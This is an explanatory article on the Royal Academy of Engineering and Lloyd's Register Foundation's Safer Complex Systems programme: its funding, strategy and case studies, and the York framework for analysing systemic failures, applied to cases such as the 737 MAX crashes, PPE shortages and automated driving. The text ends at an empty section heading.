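# The Safer Complex Systems programme of Engineering X: its funding, framework and findings

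## What is the Safer Complex Systems programme, and who pays for it?

Safer Complex Systems is a £5 million programme on how to keep people safe when they depend on power grids, railways, hospitals, food supply and other systems too interconnected for the usual methods of safety engineering. It is part of Engineering X, an international collaboration that the Royal Academy of Engineering and the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation founded in 2019. The Academy runs the programme and the Foundation pays for it. Most of the work concerns infrastructure and public services, with software and artificial intelligence as one strand.

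Safety engineers have traditionally worked on systems with a clear boundary and an owner, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant. They list what can go wrong within the boundary, estimate how often it would happen and how bad it would be, and add protection until the remaining risk is acceptable. This method works less well when the danger comes through connections to other systems with other owners. Roger Kemp, the railway engineer who chairs the programme's advisory group, gives the example of Storm Desmond, which hit the United Kingdom in 2015. Duckett recounts in *Engineering X outlines strategy for the profession to lead on safety* that the resulting power cut disabled phone networks, cash machines and petrol pumps.

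### The basic terms

The programme's definitions come from *Safer Complex Systems* (2021) by McDermid, Burton and colleagues, a report that Engineering X commissioned from the University of York. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. On a staircase, for example, the harm might be a broken hip, and the risk depends on how often people fall and how badly they are hurt. The staircase is safe once a handrail and decent lighting have reduced that risk to a level people will accept, which is never zero.

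Under these definitions, exhaust fumes are a safety matter, even though the harm reaches people through the air and may take years, but a computer failure that only costs a bank money is not. The definitions don't specify who decides when a risk is acceptable, and the programme has not settled that. None of the discussion groups at its September 2020 workshop could come up with a formulation, according to Kemp (2020), in *Safer Complex Systems workshop 2020*.

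A system is an arrangement of parts that together do something the parts do not do separately. McDermid and colleagues at York call a system complex if some of its behaviour cannot be predicted from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. For example, someone who understood every car, driver and junction in a city still could not predict where traffic would jam. The appearance of such behaviour in the whole system is called emergence. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a crowd of protesters that turns into a riot, where it is often hard to say afterwards what triggered the change.

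Whether a system is complex does not depend on its size. The York team count Conway's Game of Life as complex, though it is only a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. It fits their definition slightly awkwardly, since anyone who runs the rules forward will get the exact pattern. But in general, nobody can work out the outcome from the rules without running them.

Some complex systems are designed as a whole, such as a city metro, and there is little doubt about where they end or who is responsible for their safety. An ad hoc system is one that nobody designed as a whole and that forms when separate parts come to depend on one another. Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems strategy* (2021) gives the example of the global supply chain for protective masks and gowns during the COVID-19 pandemic, which had no central authority and crossed many jurisdictions. A systemic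 failure is a failure of the whole that arises from interactions rather than from one broken part, as in Storm Desmond, where the petrol pumps themselves may have been in perfect working order.

### The founders and the money

The Academy is a charity and a fellowship of engineers. It contributes its Fellows, their contacts in industry and government, and staff used to running grant schemes. The Foundation provides the money and has a long-standing interest in the subject. It funds research, training and education on the safety of critical infrastructure. In a note published by the University of York (2020), the Foundation said it works partly through the "societal benefit activities" of its trading group, Lloyd's Register, which is best known for inspecting and classifying ships.

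Lloyd's Register Foundation invested £15 million in 2019 to help establish Engineering X and gave this programme a £5 million grant, according to its *Engineering X Safer Complex Systems*. The Royal Academy of Engineering launched the collaboration with four programmes, including Safer Complex Systems. The Foundation was also a partner in two of the others, one on safely decommissioning worn-out structures and products and one on engineering skills in emerging economies. The fourth, on university partnerships, used money from the British government's Newton Fund.

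The Foundation lists the Safer Complex Systems grant as running from 2018 to 2025. That start date is before Engineering X existed, so the period presumably includes the preparatory work.

### From a safety review to a strategy

The preparatory work for the programme was a review of global safety challenges. According to the strategy, the Foundation commissioned the review in 2018, but Kemp's workshop report dates the published version to 2017. The review repeatedly referred to complex systems and the danger when they fail. The Foundation and the Academy took up the theme and launched the programme in April or June 2019; Engineering X's own pages give both months.

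On 19 July 2019 the Academy brought together 43 experts from universities, industry, government and regulators. Engineering X wrote that the participants "confirmed our views" that the safety management tools of the past no longer suited the problem, which suggests that the organisers already held this view. The participants also asked for a study of what was already known. Dame Judith Hackitt, who chairs the programme's board, closed the day by listing doubts, including whether the subject was really safety or "resilience or something else" (Engineering X's *Safer Complex Systems resources* reproduces her remarks).

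That autumn the Academy invited ideas from anyone in the world about complex systems with safety problems. The invitation, which Thomas (2019) forwarded in *Safer Complex Systems funding and research opportunities*, covered topics from food supply and voting systems to climate change and machine learning.

Engineering X commissioned the University of York to do the study in December 2019, and the university announced the contract in April 2020. John McDermid, a professor of software safety, led a team of four. He also directed York's Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which has the same funder but covers only the safety of autonomous machines of the kind discussed in *The Safety of Autonomy* by McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues. Safer Complex Systems also covers floods, railways and nursing homes.

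The York team finished a first draft by the end of April 2020. An advisory group of 30 reviewed it, and the team completed the report that September. It was published in July 2021. The report's main product is the York framework, a scheme for tracing how complexity leads to systemic failure and where people can intervene. The University of York had described the study as a first step towards a "final Global Foresight Review", but the 2021 strategy contains no plan for one.

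Engineering X presented the York report at a second, larger workshop, held online on 25 September 2020 with 131 participants from 20 countries. Just over half came from universities, 17% from industry and 8% from government. Participants also discussed the conclusions of a smaller meeting that May on very large structures such as dams, ships and towers, which Engineering X had organised with University College London and the Building Research Establishment. They found the York framework useful, but Kemp adds that it had been tested on only a limited range of systems. They asked for more testing, and for work on definitions, acceptable risk, regulation, case studies, education and diversity. Much of the 2021 strategy responds to these requests.

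### Who decides, and what they set out to do

A small board led by Hackitt sets the programme's direction. Hackitt chaired the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, from 2007 to 2016, and then led the government's review of building regulations after the Grenfell Tower fire. The other members named in Engineering X's *Meet the Programme Board* are Jan Przydatek of the Foundation, Jonathan Earthy of Lloyd's Register and Nick Starkey of the Academy. Hackitt is an Academy trustee, so all four have ties to one of the founders or to the trading group. Przydatek also sits on the board of the Assuring Autonomy programme.

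The Technical Advisory Group, led by Kemp, gives the board outside technical advice but cannot direct it. Its members include systems engineers, a sociologist and a water specialist.

The strategy divides the programme into three phases:

- **Learn (2019 to 2021):** consult experts, find out what needs to change and who could change it.
- **Build (2021 to 2023):** assemble a community and give it teaching materials and ways to share knowledge.
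- **Lead (2023 onwards):** win recognition for engineers as leading voices on the safety of complex systems, and support other professions.

The goal of the last phase is to give the profession standing, which is different from reducing deaths. The strategy sets no numerical target for either.

The later phases share four areas of work. "Govern" supports experiments in regulation suited to complex systems. "Educate" produces case studies and teaching tools. "Advocate" is meant to help engineers who spot a systemic risk to be heard by senior managers, on the premise that somebody nearly always saw the disaster coming. "Convene" covers the workshops and networks that contribute to the other three. Each area was to have its own steering committee, but when the strategy came out only Educate had a chair, Brian Collins of University College London. The areas have developed unevenly since then.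 Engineering X's programme page has resources on case studies, governance and systems approaches, but no separate heading for advocacy.

### What the programme has funded

After the York study came a set of 19 case studies, which the Royal Academy of Engineering announced in July 2021.

| Subject | Project lead |
|---|---|
| Social innovators as a "sensing network" for humanitarian problems | Matías Rojas De Luca, Socialab |
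| The 2011 Brisbane flood | Giuliano Punzo, University of Sheffield |
| Failures in Edinburgh schools | Jonathan Gosling, Cardiff University |
| Resilience to major safety events in industry | Richard Taylor, University of Bristol |
| A ferry disaster (UK and Belgium) | Chengi Kuo, University of Strathclyde |
| The Bexley train crash | Chris Elliott, Pitchill Consulting |
| Adaptive regulation in the Dutch Delta Programme | Richard Judge, Bartlett Judge Associates |
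| The Hatfield derailment | Roger Kemp, Lancaster University |
| Reducing train accident risk | Brian Tomlinson, Network Rail |
| Fire in informal settlements in Dhaka and Cape Town | Danielle Antonellis, Kindling |
| Structural integrity of energy infrastructure | Yin Jin Janin, TWI |
| Evacuating rural communities from wildfire | Steve Gwynne, Movement Strategies |
| Australian climate extremes and transport networks | Kristen MacAskill, University of Cambridge |
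| Cycling in Colombia during the pandemic | Andrés Medaglia, Universidad de Los Andes |
| Uncertainty in complex systems | Richard Judge, Bartlett Judge Associates |
| Humanitarian supply chains during the pandemic | Claire Travers, Field Ready |
| Nursing home care in Australia | Joachim Sturmberg, University of Newcastle |
| A railway for all seasons | Brian Haddock, Network Rail |
| A simpler and safer nuclear sector | Francis Livens, University of Manchester |

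Four of the nineteen studies are about railways, and none has AI in its title. The set was published in 2022 with 18 studies by Engineering X's count, one fewer than the nineteen. They were developed over 18 months under Collins's committee.

Some of the money went to people who were already advising the programme. Kemp chaired the advisory group, Elliott had sat on it for the York study, and Engineering X thanks Judge in the strategy for giving time to the programme's governance. This is hard to avoid in a small field, and Collins, not Kemp, chaired the selection panel. But the overlap means the case studies are not a wholly independent test of the programme's ideas.

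The available sources give few of the individual sums. Thomas (2020) reports in *Engineering X launches Safer Complex Systems research opportunity* that Hackitt's call for case studies offered up to £50,000 to support their development. If that was the ceiling for each study, nineteen would have cost at most £950,000, under a fifth of the budget. Neither the strategy nor the Academy's announcement breaks the budget down by recipient. York announced its contract without a value, and the programme page gives no sums for the work on governance.

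From 2024 the programme turned to Colombia's move away from fossil fuels. The Academy already had a decade of partnerships in the country. A symposium in Medellín that April led to five small grants in June, listed in Engineering X's *Frontiers Symposia in Colombia*. Three went to projects in Colombia, including one on mining communities in the northern region of La Guajira. The other two went to Strathmore University, for work on community energy in Kenya, and to a company in Kathmandu, for work on used electric-vehicle batteries in Nepal.

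### Is it still running?

The Foundation's page describes the project in the past tense, with 2025 as its last year. The Academy's pages describe the programme as still running, and the grants support this. In July 2025 Engineering X advertised for an organisation to manage a "systems hub" for Colombian energy, a body that would coordinate companies, ministries and communities without running projects of its own. Engineering X's *A Systems Hub for a Safe and Sustainable Energy Transition in Colombia* lists £500,500 for operations and £230,000 for projects by other organisations, with work planned from November 2025 to late 2028.

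The hub has since opened in Bogotá under the name InterNodos, and Movilizatorio, a social innovation laboratory there, runs it day to day. The Royal Academy of Engineering's announcement, *Engineering X launches first-of-its-kind hub*, identifies it as a Safer Complex Systems project and confirms the total of £730,500 over an initial three years. The Foundation's chief executive, Ruth Boumphrey, welcomed the hub in the Foundation's own version of the announcement, so the funder is still supportive.

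In August 2026 Engineering X was still working on five programmes under the themes of energy, waste and skills, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Open Grant Call Applicant Guidance Notes* (2026). Complex systems are not listed as a separate theme. The most likely explanation is that the original grant period ended in 2025 and the programme has continued in a narrower form, with the Colombian hub as its main commitment. When the hub was announced, neither founder said whether the £730,500 was the remainder of the £5 million or new money.

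## How does the York framework explain why complex systems fail?

The York framework describes a systemic failure as the end of a chain of causes. Something makes a system complex, the complexity makes it behave in ways its operators and regulators did not expect, and people are harmed if nobody intervenes. McDermid and colleagues wanted managers, engineers, regulators and lay readers in every industry to discuss such failures in the same terms, so most of the framework is vocabulary, grouped into categories.

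### Layers and elements

The framework's boxes fall into three layers. Governance consists of laws, standards and other incentives, through which governments express how much risk society will accept. Management is the coordination of design, operation and maintenance, often across companies with separate contracts and trade secrets. The task and technical layer contains the equipment, the people who use it, and people who bear its risks without having agreed to.

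Each layer has the same six elements. Three form the chain: causes of complexity, their consequences, and systemic failures. Design-time controls reduce the risk before a system goes into use, and operation-time controls reduce it while the system runs. Exacerbating factors make the complexity worse or hinder the controls. The table gives examples of each.

| Element | Governance | Management | Task and technical |
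|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of complexity | Several jurisdictions; fast technological change | No single owner; old design choices that constrain new ones | Many connections between parts; people and machines sharing decisions |
| Consequences | Regulation that lags behind technology | Risk that passes unnoticed from one party to another | Semantic gap; tipping points |
| Systemic failures | Inadequate regulatory control | Unanticipated risks | Authority mismatch |
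| Design-time controls | Standards that set outcomes instead of methods | Supply chain management | Hazard analysis; backup systems |
| Operation-time controls | Accident investigation; safety alerts | Contingency planning | Human oversight; emergency rehearsals |
| Exacerbating factors | No coordinating authority | Casual labour; no spare capacity | Improbable events |

The semantic gap is the difference between what people want from a system and what they can specify. A tipping point is a sudden change in behaviour with no obvious trigger.

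Many of the controls are existing good practice. In December 2014, for example, an old software fault took down a computer system at NATS, which runs air traffic control over England and Wales. Controllers switched to manual procedures that they had rehearsed, and departures from London stopped. The system was back in just over an hour, and nobody recorded a safety incident. McDermid and colleagues present this as a chain that operation-time controls stopped before its last step. An ad hoc system has no design stage, so operation-time controls are the only ones available for it.

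### Eight kinds of systemic failure

Safety engineers have standard lists of the ways in which a component can fail. It may do nothing when it should act, act when it should not, or give a wrong result. McDermid and colleagues knew of no such list for whole systems, so they drew one up. They call it the most novel part of the framework and the part most likely to change. It has eight classes:

- Inappropriate deployment decisions (governance): an unsafe system goes into use, or a beneficial one stays out of use because people are not ready for it.
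- Inadequate regulatory control (governance): regulators let an unsafe design enter service or stay there.
- Accountability mismatch (management): the law offers no way to hold the responsible parties to account. Uber had no case to answer in Arizona after one of its automated test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.
- Inequitable risk distribution (management): some groups bear much more of the danger than others, as ethnic minorities and poorer people did with COVID-19.
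- Unanticipated risks (management): the system poses a danger that nobody expected during its development, such as the external cladding added to Grenfell Tower.
- Model mismatch (task and technical): the machine's picture of the world differs from that of its operators. An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in bad weather, but its computers still registered it as flying and held back the ground brakes for about 10 seconds.
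- Authority mismatch (task and technical): the people responsible for safety lack the power to act.
- Decision mismatch (task and technical): a decision fits the available data but is unsafe in its full context. At a Galway hospital in 2012, the care plan for a woman who was miscarrying was to "await events" while she developed sepsis, and she died.

The framework's categories overlap in places. McDermid and colleagues define accountability mismatch twice in the same words, once as a consequence of complexity and once as a systemic failure. They also accept that every machine's model of the world is partial and slightly out of date, so a mismatch only counts when it is large enough to affect safety, but they do not say how large that is.

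### How failure passes between layers

The links between the layers come from dependability engineering, where the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie and others distinguished faults, errors and failures. For example, a bug in a lift's software is a fault. It can cause an error, such as the lift storing the wrong floor number, and the error can cause a failure, such as the doors opening between floors. For a hospital that relies on the lift, this failure is a new fault, and the sequence can start again one level up.

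McDermid and colleagues apply the same sequence of fault, error and failure to their layers. The causes of complexity correspond to faults, the consequences to errors, and the systemic failures to failures. A systemic failure in governance becomes a fault in management. If management also fails, that failure becomes a fault in the task and technical layer, which is usually where people get hurt. Design-time controls prevent or remove faults, while operation-time controls help a system tolerate them and recover.

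They illustrate the first step with the German E. coli outbreak of 2011, which by their count made 4,321 people ill and killed 50. Investigators eventually traced it to beansprouts from an organic farm in Lower Saxony, which had passed the required test. In the framework's terms, standards had fallen behind the food network they covered (a consequence of complexity), and this led to inadequate regulatory control (a systemic failure in governance). Food companies had no common rules for recording where produce came from, so managers had to decide what to destroy without good information. Hamburg at first blamed Spanish cucumbers, and farmers received €210 million for produce they had to throw away.

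The explanation is plausible, but a test that misses the bacteria is also an ordinary component failure. McDermid and colleagues do not show how much of the outbreak better regulation would have prevented. They also leave open whether the beansprouts were the true source, because investigators of complex supply networks may stop at the first explanation that fits.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved all three layers of the framework. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines than earlier 737s and added software called MCAS to deal with their effect on stability. MCAS pushed the nose down in certain conditions, which it detected with a single sensor. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed.

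McDermid and colleagues took their account from the preliminary findings of a committee of the US House of Representatives. The committee described heavy financial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus, and found that managers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The York team class the FAA's decision to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash as inadequate regulatory control, and the pilots' extreme difficulty in overriding MCAS as an authority mismatch.

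McDermid's later talk, *Identifying and Addressing Challenges for Safe and Secure Complex Systems* (2023), added a management failure (unanticipated risks) and labelled the technical failure a model mismatch instead. Both technical labels are defensible, but if one of the framework's authors can sort the same accidents in two ways, other users probably will too.

The case also shows that failure can spread upwards through the layers. On the committee's account, commercial pressure inside Boeing weakened the regulator, which then approved Boeing's design. The York diagram of the layers shows effects going only downwards, from governance to the equipment.

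### A worked example: protective equipment in early 2020

McDermid and colleagues apply the whole framework to the supply of masks, gowns and other equipment for health workers in Britain and the United States during the first three months of the COVID-19 pandemic. According to McDermid, Garnett and colleagues (2021), in *An Initial Framework Assessing the Safety of Complex Systems*, this supply network was an ad hoc system, the kind whose behaviour is harder to predict.

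The chain begins with a sudden worldwide rise in demand while scientists were unsure how the virus spread. Officials were slow to recognise how much equipment hospitals would need.

In the confusion that followed, the American government first rejected and then accepted KN95 masks, which meet a Chinese standard equivalent to the usual N95. It was unclear whether suppliers should honour contracts to export masks. Hospitals turned to unusual ways of buying. One senior clinician inspected a shipment in person and made sure federal officials did not take it.

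The chain ends with a widespread shortage. Frontline staff reused equipment and worked at greater risk of infection.

Design-time controls existed, but they were largely ineffective. Some emergency stockpiles had run down. Hospitals invoked their contingency contracts, but some overseas suppliers were putting their own countries first or faced government controls. British planners had also left out social care. Kemp reports that participants at the programme's September 2020 workshop attributed this to a badly drawn boundary, because planners had treated the system as one for health alone, and that social care professionals said nobody had listened to them early on.

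The operation-time controls were largely improvised. Companies converted factories, universities donated laboratory equipment, and people who could not do their normal jobs sewed scrubs at home. Exacerbating factors included different standards in different countries, slow approval of new products and a shortage of freight.

The example combines events that a ministry, a hospital and a mask manufacturer would each have seen only in part. It doesn't show which events mattered most, or whether full stockpiles alone would have been enough. McDermid and colleagues relied heavily on early media reports, and admit that the scientific uncertainty could equally count as an exacerbating factor.

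### Where the framework came from

The layers come from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who divided risk management into six levels, from government down to the work itself. McDermid and colleagues reduced these to three and added the technical side. The arrangement of causes, outcomes and controls resembles a bow-tie diagram, which shows a dangerous event in the middle, its causes on the left, its outcomes on the right and protective barriers on both sides. The York team also see their work as complementing the normal accident theory of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that systemic failures in complex systems are inevitable. If Perrow is right, the team's controls can make such failures rarer or milder but not eliminate them.

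One early motivation for the work was Watchkeeper, a British Army drone that had crashed five times, far more often than its safety analysis predicted. The York researchers filled in the framework's boxes from nearly 30 cases, including the Challenger space shuttle and Hurricane Katrina. They also held a workshop with 24 invited guests in February 2020 and sent out a questionnaire, most of whose respondents were British. Of the 33 people who answered a question about the main causes of complexity in their sector, nine named increasing automation and seven named regulation.

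This is a small base for a framework intended to work across sectors worldwide. The cases that illustrate the framework also shaped it, so their fit is unsurprising. The programme's later case studies were a chance to try it on new material.

McDermid and colleagues expect such a framework to mature in three stages. A descriptive framework helps people describe a system or classify the causes of an accident. An analytical one would help them assess a system before it runs, for example to predict its risks and choose controls. A generative one would itself produce part of the safety work, such as a draft of the safety case, the reasoned argument that a system is safe enough to operate.

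They place their framework at the first stage. To reach the second, they would need to establish which controls work against which causes, add mathematical models and list failures in more detail. A model mismatch, for instance, might arise because the machine's model omits something important, lags behind events or contradicts the models that other systems use. In May 2023, McDermid described the framework as still "largely descriptive" and knew of only a few uses, mainly after the event.

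### Does a chain suit a complex system?

McDermid and colleagues arrange the failures of complex systems along a line from cause to effect, although they warn that simple, linear paths of cause and effect do not capture how these systems behave.

According to Kemp, some participants at the September 2020 workshop similarly objected that the framework assumes a smooth path from causes to failure, even though information is often missing and established methods may not be able to analyse the steps. They found the distinction between causes and consequences confusing. They also thought the framework suited static projects better than systems whose owners, boundaries and aims keep changing, because people using a standard scheme may forget to ask whether it still describes the current system.

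McDermid and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They write that the relationships are "more subtle than a simple cause-effect relationship" and that the layers influence each other repeatedly over time, so some analyses will need a different diagram. They left out the detailed links to keep the framework easy to read. That is a reasonable choice if the framework is meant as a vocabulary, but harder to defend if it is meant as an explanation, because most of the explanation would have to come from the missing links.

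The York diagram cannot show feedback loops, because its chain of causes runs only from left to right. In the protective equipment example, exposed clinicians fell ill, and the diagram includes the resulting staff shortages. But it cannot show how those shortages fed back into the system by putting more pressure on the remaining clinicians. The chain works better for aviation, where each layer has somebody in charge, but the older safety methods already worked well there.

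### Complicated or complex?

Another possibility is that most of these systems aren't complex. The safety researcher Cooper (2024) argues in *Rule-6 tames complexity* that organisations are only complicated, meaning that they have many parts but their effects have clear causes. Cooper criticises complexity thinking in general and does not mention the York framework.

Cooper uses six rules from the physicist Michel Baranger to define a complex system. Such a system has many interdependent parts, whose interactions can have effects out of proportion to their inputs. It has structure at several scales, produces emergent behaviour, and mixes order with chaos and cooperation with competition. Cooper could not think of any management or production system inside an organisation that meets all six rules, and concludes that accidents are "foreseeable breakdowns in complicated systems". On this view,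 safety professionals who call accidents unpredictable have learned to be helpless, and should look for where people both cooperate and compete, such as two rival managers on one project, and put controls there.

Failing to think of an example is weak evidence, and Cooper illustrates most of the rules with cases from organisations. Cooper's example for the sixth rule is the conflict between production and safety at BP before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The two sides also define complexity differently. McDermid and colleagues agree that an aircraft is merely complicated, but they count a multinational company as complex because it can change its own purpose, for example from selling products to selling services. McDermid has since described complexity as a spectrum with several dimensions, which makes a sharp line between complicated and complex systems less important.

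The York team has more difficulty explaining whether the accidents were foreseeable. They call the 737 MAX crashes systemic because the danger emerged from the whole system, including the pilots, and might not have been predictable from the parts and their failures. But they concede that a simulation with pilots responding to failures could have exposed the danger. Boeing could therefore have found it before anyone died. The concession is still consistent with the team's definition of complexity, because running a simulation is different from working out the result in advance.

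According to the House committee's preliminary findings, Boeing knew that pilots might have only 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation of MCAS, but withheld this information. Similarly, engineers at the company that made the Challenger shuttle's booster rockets had opposed the launch.

So Cooper's objection has some force against the York team's cases of designed systems, where the layers mainly help to explain why the people who could have acted on a known danger did not hear of it or were not persuaded to act. It is weaker against ad hoc systems. Cooper accepts that organisations operate in complex environments, and a supply network that spans many companies and governments is such an environment. Planners could foresee that a pandemic would cause a shortage of masks, so they had stockpiles. They would have found it much harder to foresee how export controls, changing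 mask standards and a lack of freight would combine.

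## What does the framework say about software and AI, and who has built on it?

McDermid and colleagues class an aircraft as complicated rather than complex, but they see many characteristics of a complex system in machine learning, even in an AI component with one narrow job. They give AI less than two of their report's roughly 140 pages and treat it as a topic that cuts across every sector, like international differences and diversity.

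In machine learning, engineers feed a program examples and adjust it until its answers are good enough, instead of writing the rules for the task themselves. The AI section of the 2020 York report gives two examples of uses then in development: software that detects obstacles for self-driving cars and software that helps doctors treat sepsis.

### Why a small component counts as complex

Such a component's behaviour is hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that people used to make. It also often works in surroundings too varied to describe in advance. For example, when Volvo began testing automated driving in Australia in 2017, its Swedish designers had trained the system on deer and elk. It could not predict the movements of kangaroos, which account for 90% of Australian collisions between vehicles and animals.

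*Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (2021), which Burton, McDermid and colleagues wrote after their York report, describes how these uncertainties combine. A car's sensors measure the road imperfectly, its algorithms interpret the measurements imperfectly, and the car acts on the result. Other road users then react to the car, and the software has to interpret their reactions as part of the next scene. These interactions can become dangerous even if every part is working.

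This argument depends more on the street environment than on the software. The same kind of classifier sorting bottles in a factory would have stable surroundings, so it might count as complicated rather than complex, though its workings would still be hard to explain.

### AI in the three layers

At the governance layer, McDermid and colleagues focus mainly on gaps in accountability. If an automated system makes a harmful decision that nobody can easily explain, it is unclear whether to blame the manufacturer, the operator or the user. It is also unclear how the system should behave when every option is hazardous, or how to keep it from discriminating. Oversight may also be scattered. In Britain, an exercise on machine learning in medical diagnosis identified 13 bodies with some regulatory role.

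At the management layer, there was no agreed standard in 2020 for arguing that a machine-learning system is safe. Learned models are also very sensitive to their training conditions. McDermid and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to state the limits within which a system is safe to use, and to keep checking that users stay within them. Experienced safety engineers also often don't know machine learning, and machine-learning developers often don't know safety. One suggestion is "reverse mentoring", in which junior staff teach their seniors about the new technology.

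At the task and technical layer, the problem is uncertain output. In the York team's example, a classifier rates an object in a video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a pedestrian and 67% likely to be a road sign. These figures are illustrative, not measured. The ratings depend on millions of numerical weights, so engineers struggle to explain the change. They can try to measure and reduce the uncertainty, and design the rest of the system to tolerate what remains.

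Retraining a model on data from real use can improve it but can also break something that used to work. McDermid and colleagues want "monotonic" improvement, meaning that whatever engineers have already approved as safe stays safe after each update, but they do not explain how to guarantee this.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a dual carriageway in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact. At the road's limit of 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in that time, which is more than it needs to stop. But the software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software ignored her previous movement and predicted her path afresh based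 on the new label.

With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected an imminent collision, but the car did not brake. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber's engineers had designed the system to suppress braking in this situation and rely on the safety driver, who was watching a phone. The car's original emergency braking was also switched off so it would not interfere with the system under test.

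The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the most probable cause. It attributed the inattention to automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and supervision of its drivers, and Arizona's oversight of the tests.

McDermid and colleagues put more weight on the other layers:

- Governance: Arizona was trying to accommodate business as well as protect safety, and there were few rules or standards for automated driving.
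- Management: Uber lacked an effective safety culture, employed non-specialists as safety drivers and had incentives that rewarded them for not intervening.
- Task and technical: nobody had foreseen the situation in the design, and supervising the car was a critical job but a boring one.

They conclude that the software's defects did not have to lead to a death. Tesla's Autopilot automated less of the driving, but they found very similar factors in a fatal crash in which it failed to detect a lorry crossing in front of the car.

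The analysis makes a good case against relying on the driver, because someone with a dull job and a reward for leaving the controls alone is a poor last safeguard. But the Safety Board had already found most of these failings without the framework, so the analysis mainly sorts known facts. The labels also vary. The York report calls the governance failure a failure to regulate accountability, while Burton and colleagues call it a loss of regulatory control and an inappropriate decision to deploy.

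### Why established methods fall short

Safety engineers already have many ways to work out how a system might fail. The York review covers these four, among others:

- Fault tree analysis starts from a failure and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it.
- Failure modes and effects analysis starts from a fault in one component and works up to its effects.
- STAMP, developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control at any level, from the machine up to politics.
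- FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, looks for ways in which normal variations in how tasks are done can combine into something dangerous.

McDermid and colleagues identify five obstacles to using such methods on complex systems, one of which is unclear boundaries. An analyst usually must first decide what belongs to the system, and the results hold only for that choice. A study of Uber's car alone would have missed the incentives that Uber gave its drivers. An ad hoc system may not be studied at all, because nobody has noticed that it exists.

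Another obstacle is the semantic gap between what people want and what they can specify. Analysts use fault trees, failure modes analysis and STAMP to assess a system against its objectives, but an automated car's objectives can conflict. The car should obey traffic law, yet human drivers sometimes break a rule to stay safe, for example by crossing a solid line to avoid an obstacle. If nobody can specify when this is right, analysts can't tell which behaviour counts as a failure.

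Analysts cannot trace faults that nobody has thought of. In a highly connected system, these faults can also spread by routes missing from the analyst's model. McDermid and colleagues suggest adding ideas from resilience engineering, which studies how systems keep working through unexpected events.

Harm can also occur without any fault. Uber's system suppressed the brakes as its engineers intended. Similarly, a camera dazzled by low sun isn't broken. Fault trees and failure modes analysis follow the consequences of faults, so they deal poorly with parts that work as designed but not well enough.

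The remaining obstacle is that these systems change constantly. Repeating a safety analysis after a modification often costs about as much as the original, and a learned model may change every time engineers retrain it.

Systems without AI have this problem too. On British smart motorways, drivers can use the hard shoulder when electronic signs allow it. A trial with emergency refuges every 500 metres and a lower speed limit on the hard shoulder halved the number of accidents with injuries. In the later roll-out, refuges could be 1.6 kilometres apart, the usual limit of 70 miles an hour applied, and many stretches had no system to detect stopped vehicles. Accidents on the changed stretches rose significantly. McDermid and colleagues infer from limited information that the authorities either did not redo the safety analysis for the new design or redid it poorly.

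Testing cannot easily make up for weak analysis. Before releasing an automated car, a company might have to drive it for billions of miles to show statistically that it is safe enough. The company would also have to choose whether to compare the car with an expert driver in perfect conditions or an average motorist with the usual distractions.

Machine learning also weakens the classic defence of duplicating a critical part. Two or three channels do the same calculation, and if one disagrees with the others, it is probably faulty. This only works if working channels agree with each other. Two separately trained models may rate the same pedestrian differently when neither is broken, and two models trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

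McDermid and colleagues ask whether engineers could train different models that behave similarly enough to compare, and leave the question open. They think functional redundancy, where a backup does the job in another way, may be possible instead. The emergency braking that was switched off in Tempe was roughly this kind of backup.

### A justified mix, and some systems left unbuilt

McDermid and colleagues want organisations to combine methods, but they do not offer a replacement method or a definitive list of good ones. Organisations would justify their combination in a safety case, which would present the evidence that the system is safe and explain why the techniques used were sufficient. A safety management system, the processes an organisation uses to keep its operations safe, would need a similar rationale.

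This approach relies heavily on experts who can judge which methods fit and notice false assumptions. McDermid and colleagues admit that such people are scarce. They also write that no adequate methods currently exist for managing the safety of complex systems, particularly those with disruptive technology. A combination of inadequate methods may still be inadequate, even if its users justify it carefully.

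They therefore accept that engineers should leave certain kinds of system unbuilt, since nobody can assure their safety. They name no examples and expect people to decide case by case.

The framework also counts keeping a beneficial system out of use as a failure. Automated driving, for example, might reduce road accidents, more than 90% of which McDermid and colleagues attribute to human error. Refusing deployment is not an option for ad hoc systems, because nobody decides to deploy them. McDermid and colleagues call for a mechanism that would alert the authorities when such a system forms, but they do not say how it would work.

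### Looking for trouble in advance

The article on automated driving goes further than the Tempe analysis because Burton and colleagues also apply the framework before an accident has happened. They examine automated lane keeping, which drives the car under certain conditions so that the driver can do something else until the system hands back control. The British government was consulting on its introduction at the time. Burton and colleagues used the framework's categories as prompts when reviewing regulations, standards, industry practice and earlier accidents.

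Burton and colleagues found that the rules for smart motorways conflicted with the lane-keeping regulations. On a smart motorway, a red X above a lane means traffic must leave it. The lane-keeping regulations did not address these signs or require the cars to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with the regulations while continuing along a closed lane, perhaps towards a broken-down vehicle. Burton and colleagues link this problem to the fact that nobody had clearly settled who would be liable.

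Engineers who study only the car have little reason to read the rules for motorway signs. The governance layer gives them one, although a careful reader of both sets of rules could have found the conflict without a framework. This is better evidence for the framework than the accident analyses, because the authors did not know in advance what they would find. But they were testing their own framework, so it is unclear whether other analysts would find it as useful.

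### Who else has taken it up

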